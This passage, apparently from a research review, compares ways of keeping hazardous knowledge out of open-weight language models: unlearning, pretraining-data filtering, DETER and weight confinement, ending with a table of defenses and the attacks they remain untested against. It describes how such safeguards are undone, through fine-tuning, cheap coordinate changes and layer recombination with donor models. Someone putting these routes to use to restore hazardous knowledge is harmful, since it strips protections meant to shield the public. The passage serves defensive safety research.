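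The knowledge may also be recoverable without a merge. A protected RMU model would have the same activations as it did before protection, so removing the direction computed from that model alone would still restore part of the lost accuracy.

Protection doesn't have to be permanent to prevent accidents, because someone who merges models for better stories or translations isn't trying to defeat it. A merge that produces gibberish is also easier to notice than a fluent one that has regained hazardous knowledge. But protection also makes legitimate merges fail. Jang, Kim and colleagues recommend that developers clearly label protected releases.

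### Never training on the material

A developer can filter hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining data instead of removing it later. A model trained this way has no earlier version that knew the material, so the most obvious donor of layers doesn't exist.

Interest in filtering has grown partly because unlearning resists further training poorly. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods by fully fine-tuning the models on WMDP biology questions. With a wide enough range of learning rates, none prevented relearning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites work by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than unlearned ones.

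*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that methods for resisting tampering might work better if applied during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a version of this by pretraining models on a corpus without medical text and regularly interrupting the training with gradient ascent on medical knowledge. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers the models needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At one billion parameters, the model needed over 20 times as many tokens as one trained with filtering alone.

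Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether slow relearning is a reliable sign of safety. They fine-tuned two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, one filtered and one unfiltered, on biology questions. As released, the filtered model learned more slowly. They then changed its internal coordinates, which took little compute and left its outputs the same, and it learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered model. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it the slower learner of the two.

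Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once this is taken into account. Their evidence is limited to three runs per condition and one training method. On questions left out of training, the faster version of the filtered model still scored 54%, against 60% for the unfiltered one, though the runs varied by several points. Glarou and Jaggi also measure resistance by the amount of fine-tuning needed, so the same objection may apply to their result.

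Learning speed matters less for recombination, which involves no training. Filtering helps here because it leaves the receiver with little or no hazardous knowledge to recover, so the hazardous answers have to come from a donor. But a compatible donor can supply them, as in the TULIP experiments. A developer creates such a donor by also training an unfiltered version from a shared checkpoint, and a user creates one by fine-tuning the filtered model on hazardous text.

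O'Brien and colleagues' models might be used to test this on real hazardous knowledge. The filtered model could be the receiver that never learned the material, if hybrids of the two models still answer harmless questions. The hybrids may not, because the two models learned from different data for much of their training.

Filtering also has drawbacks that unlearning avoids. It can't change a model that already exists, and labeling data accurately at the scale of pretraining is difficult. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also discards useful text. The paper therefore filters individual tokens.

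*Beyond Data Filtering* proposes to confine hazardous knowledge to particular weights during training and then remove those weights. According to the paper, earlier work of this kind still succeeded when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples, too few for filtering to work. But anyone who obtained the removed weights could restore the knowledge by putting them back, so the developer would have to delete them or keep them private.

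### What researchers have tested

| Defense | Tested against | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Training against stitching | Stitching that reverses refusals | Unlearned models, block swaps and averaging |
| KUnBR | Retraining on part of the forget set | Block swaps, stitching and averaging with the original |
| UNDO | Relearning of Korean, arithmetic and WMDP topics | All hybrids with the original, and whether the parts are compatible |
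| MergeLock | Merging of fine-tuned models, with and without alignment | Unlearned models; block swaps and stitching should still work |
| MergeGuard | Merging of image classifiers | Unlearned models, block swaps and stitching |
| TRAP² | Merging of image models and math adapters, and further training after a merge | Unlearned models, block swaps and mixes with little of the edit left |
| Filtering the pretraining data | Fine-tuning on hazardous biology, including after a change of coordinates | Hybrids with a compatible model that knows the material |
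| DETER | Fine-tuning on medical papers | Hybrids, and fine-tuning after a change of coordinates |
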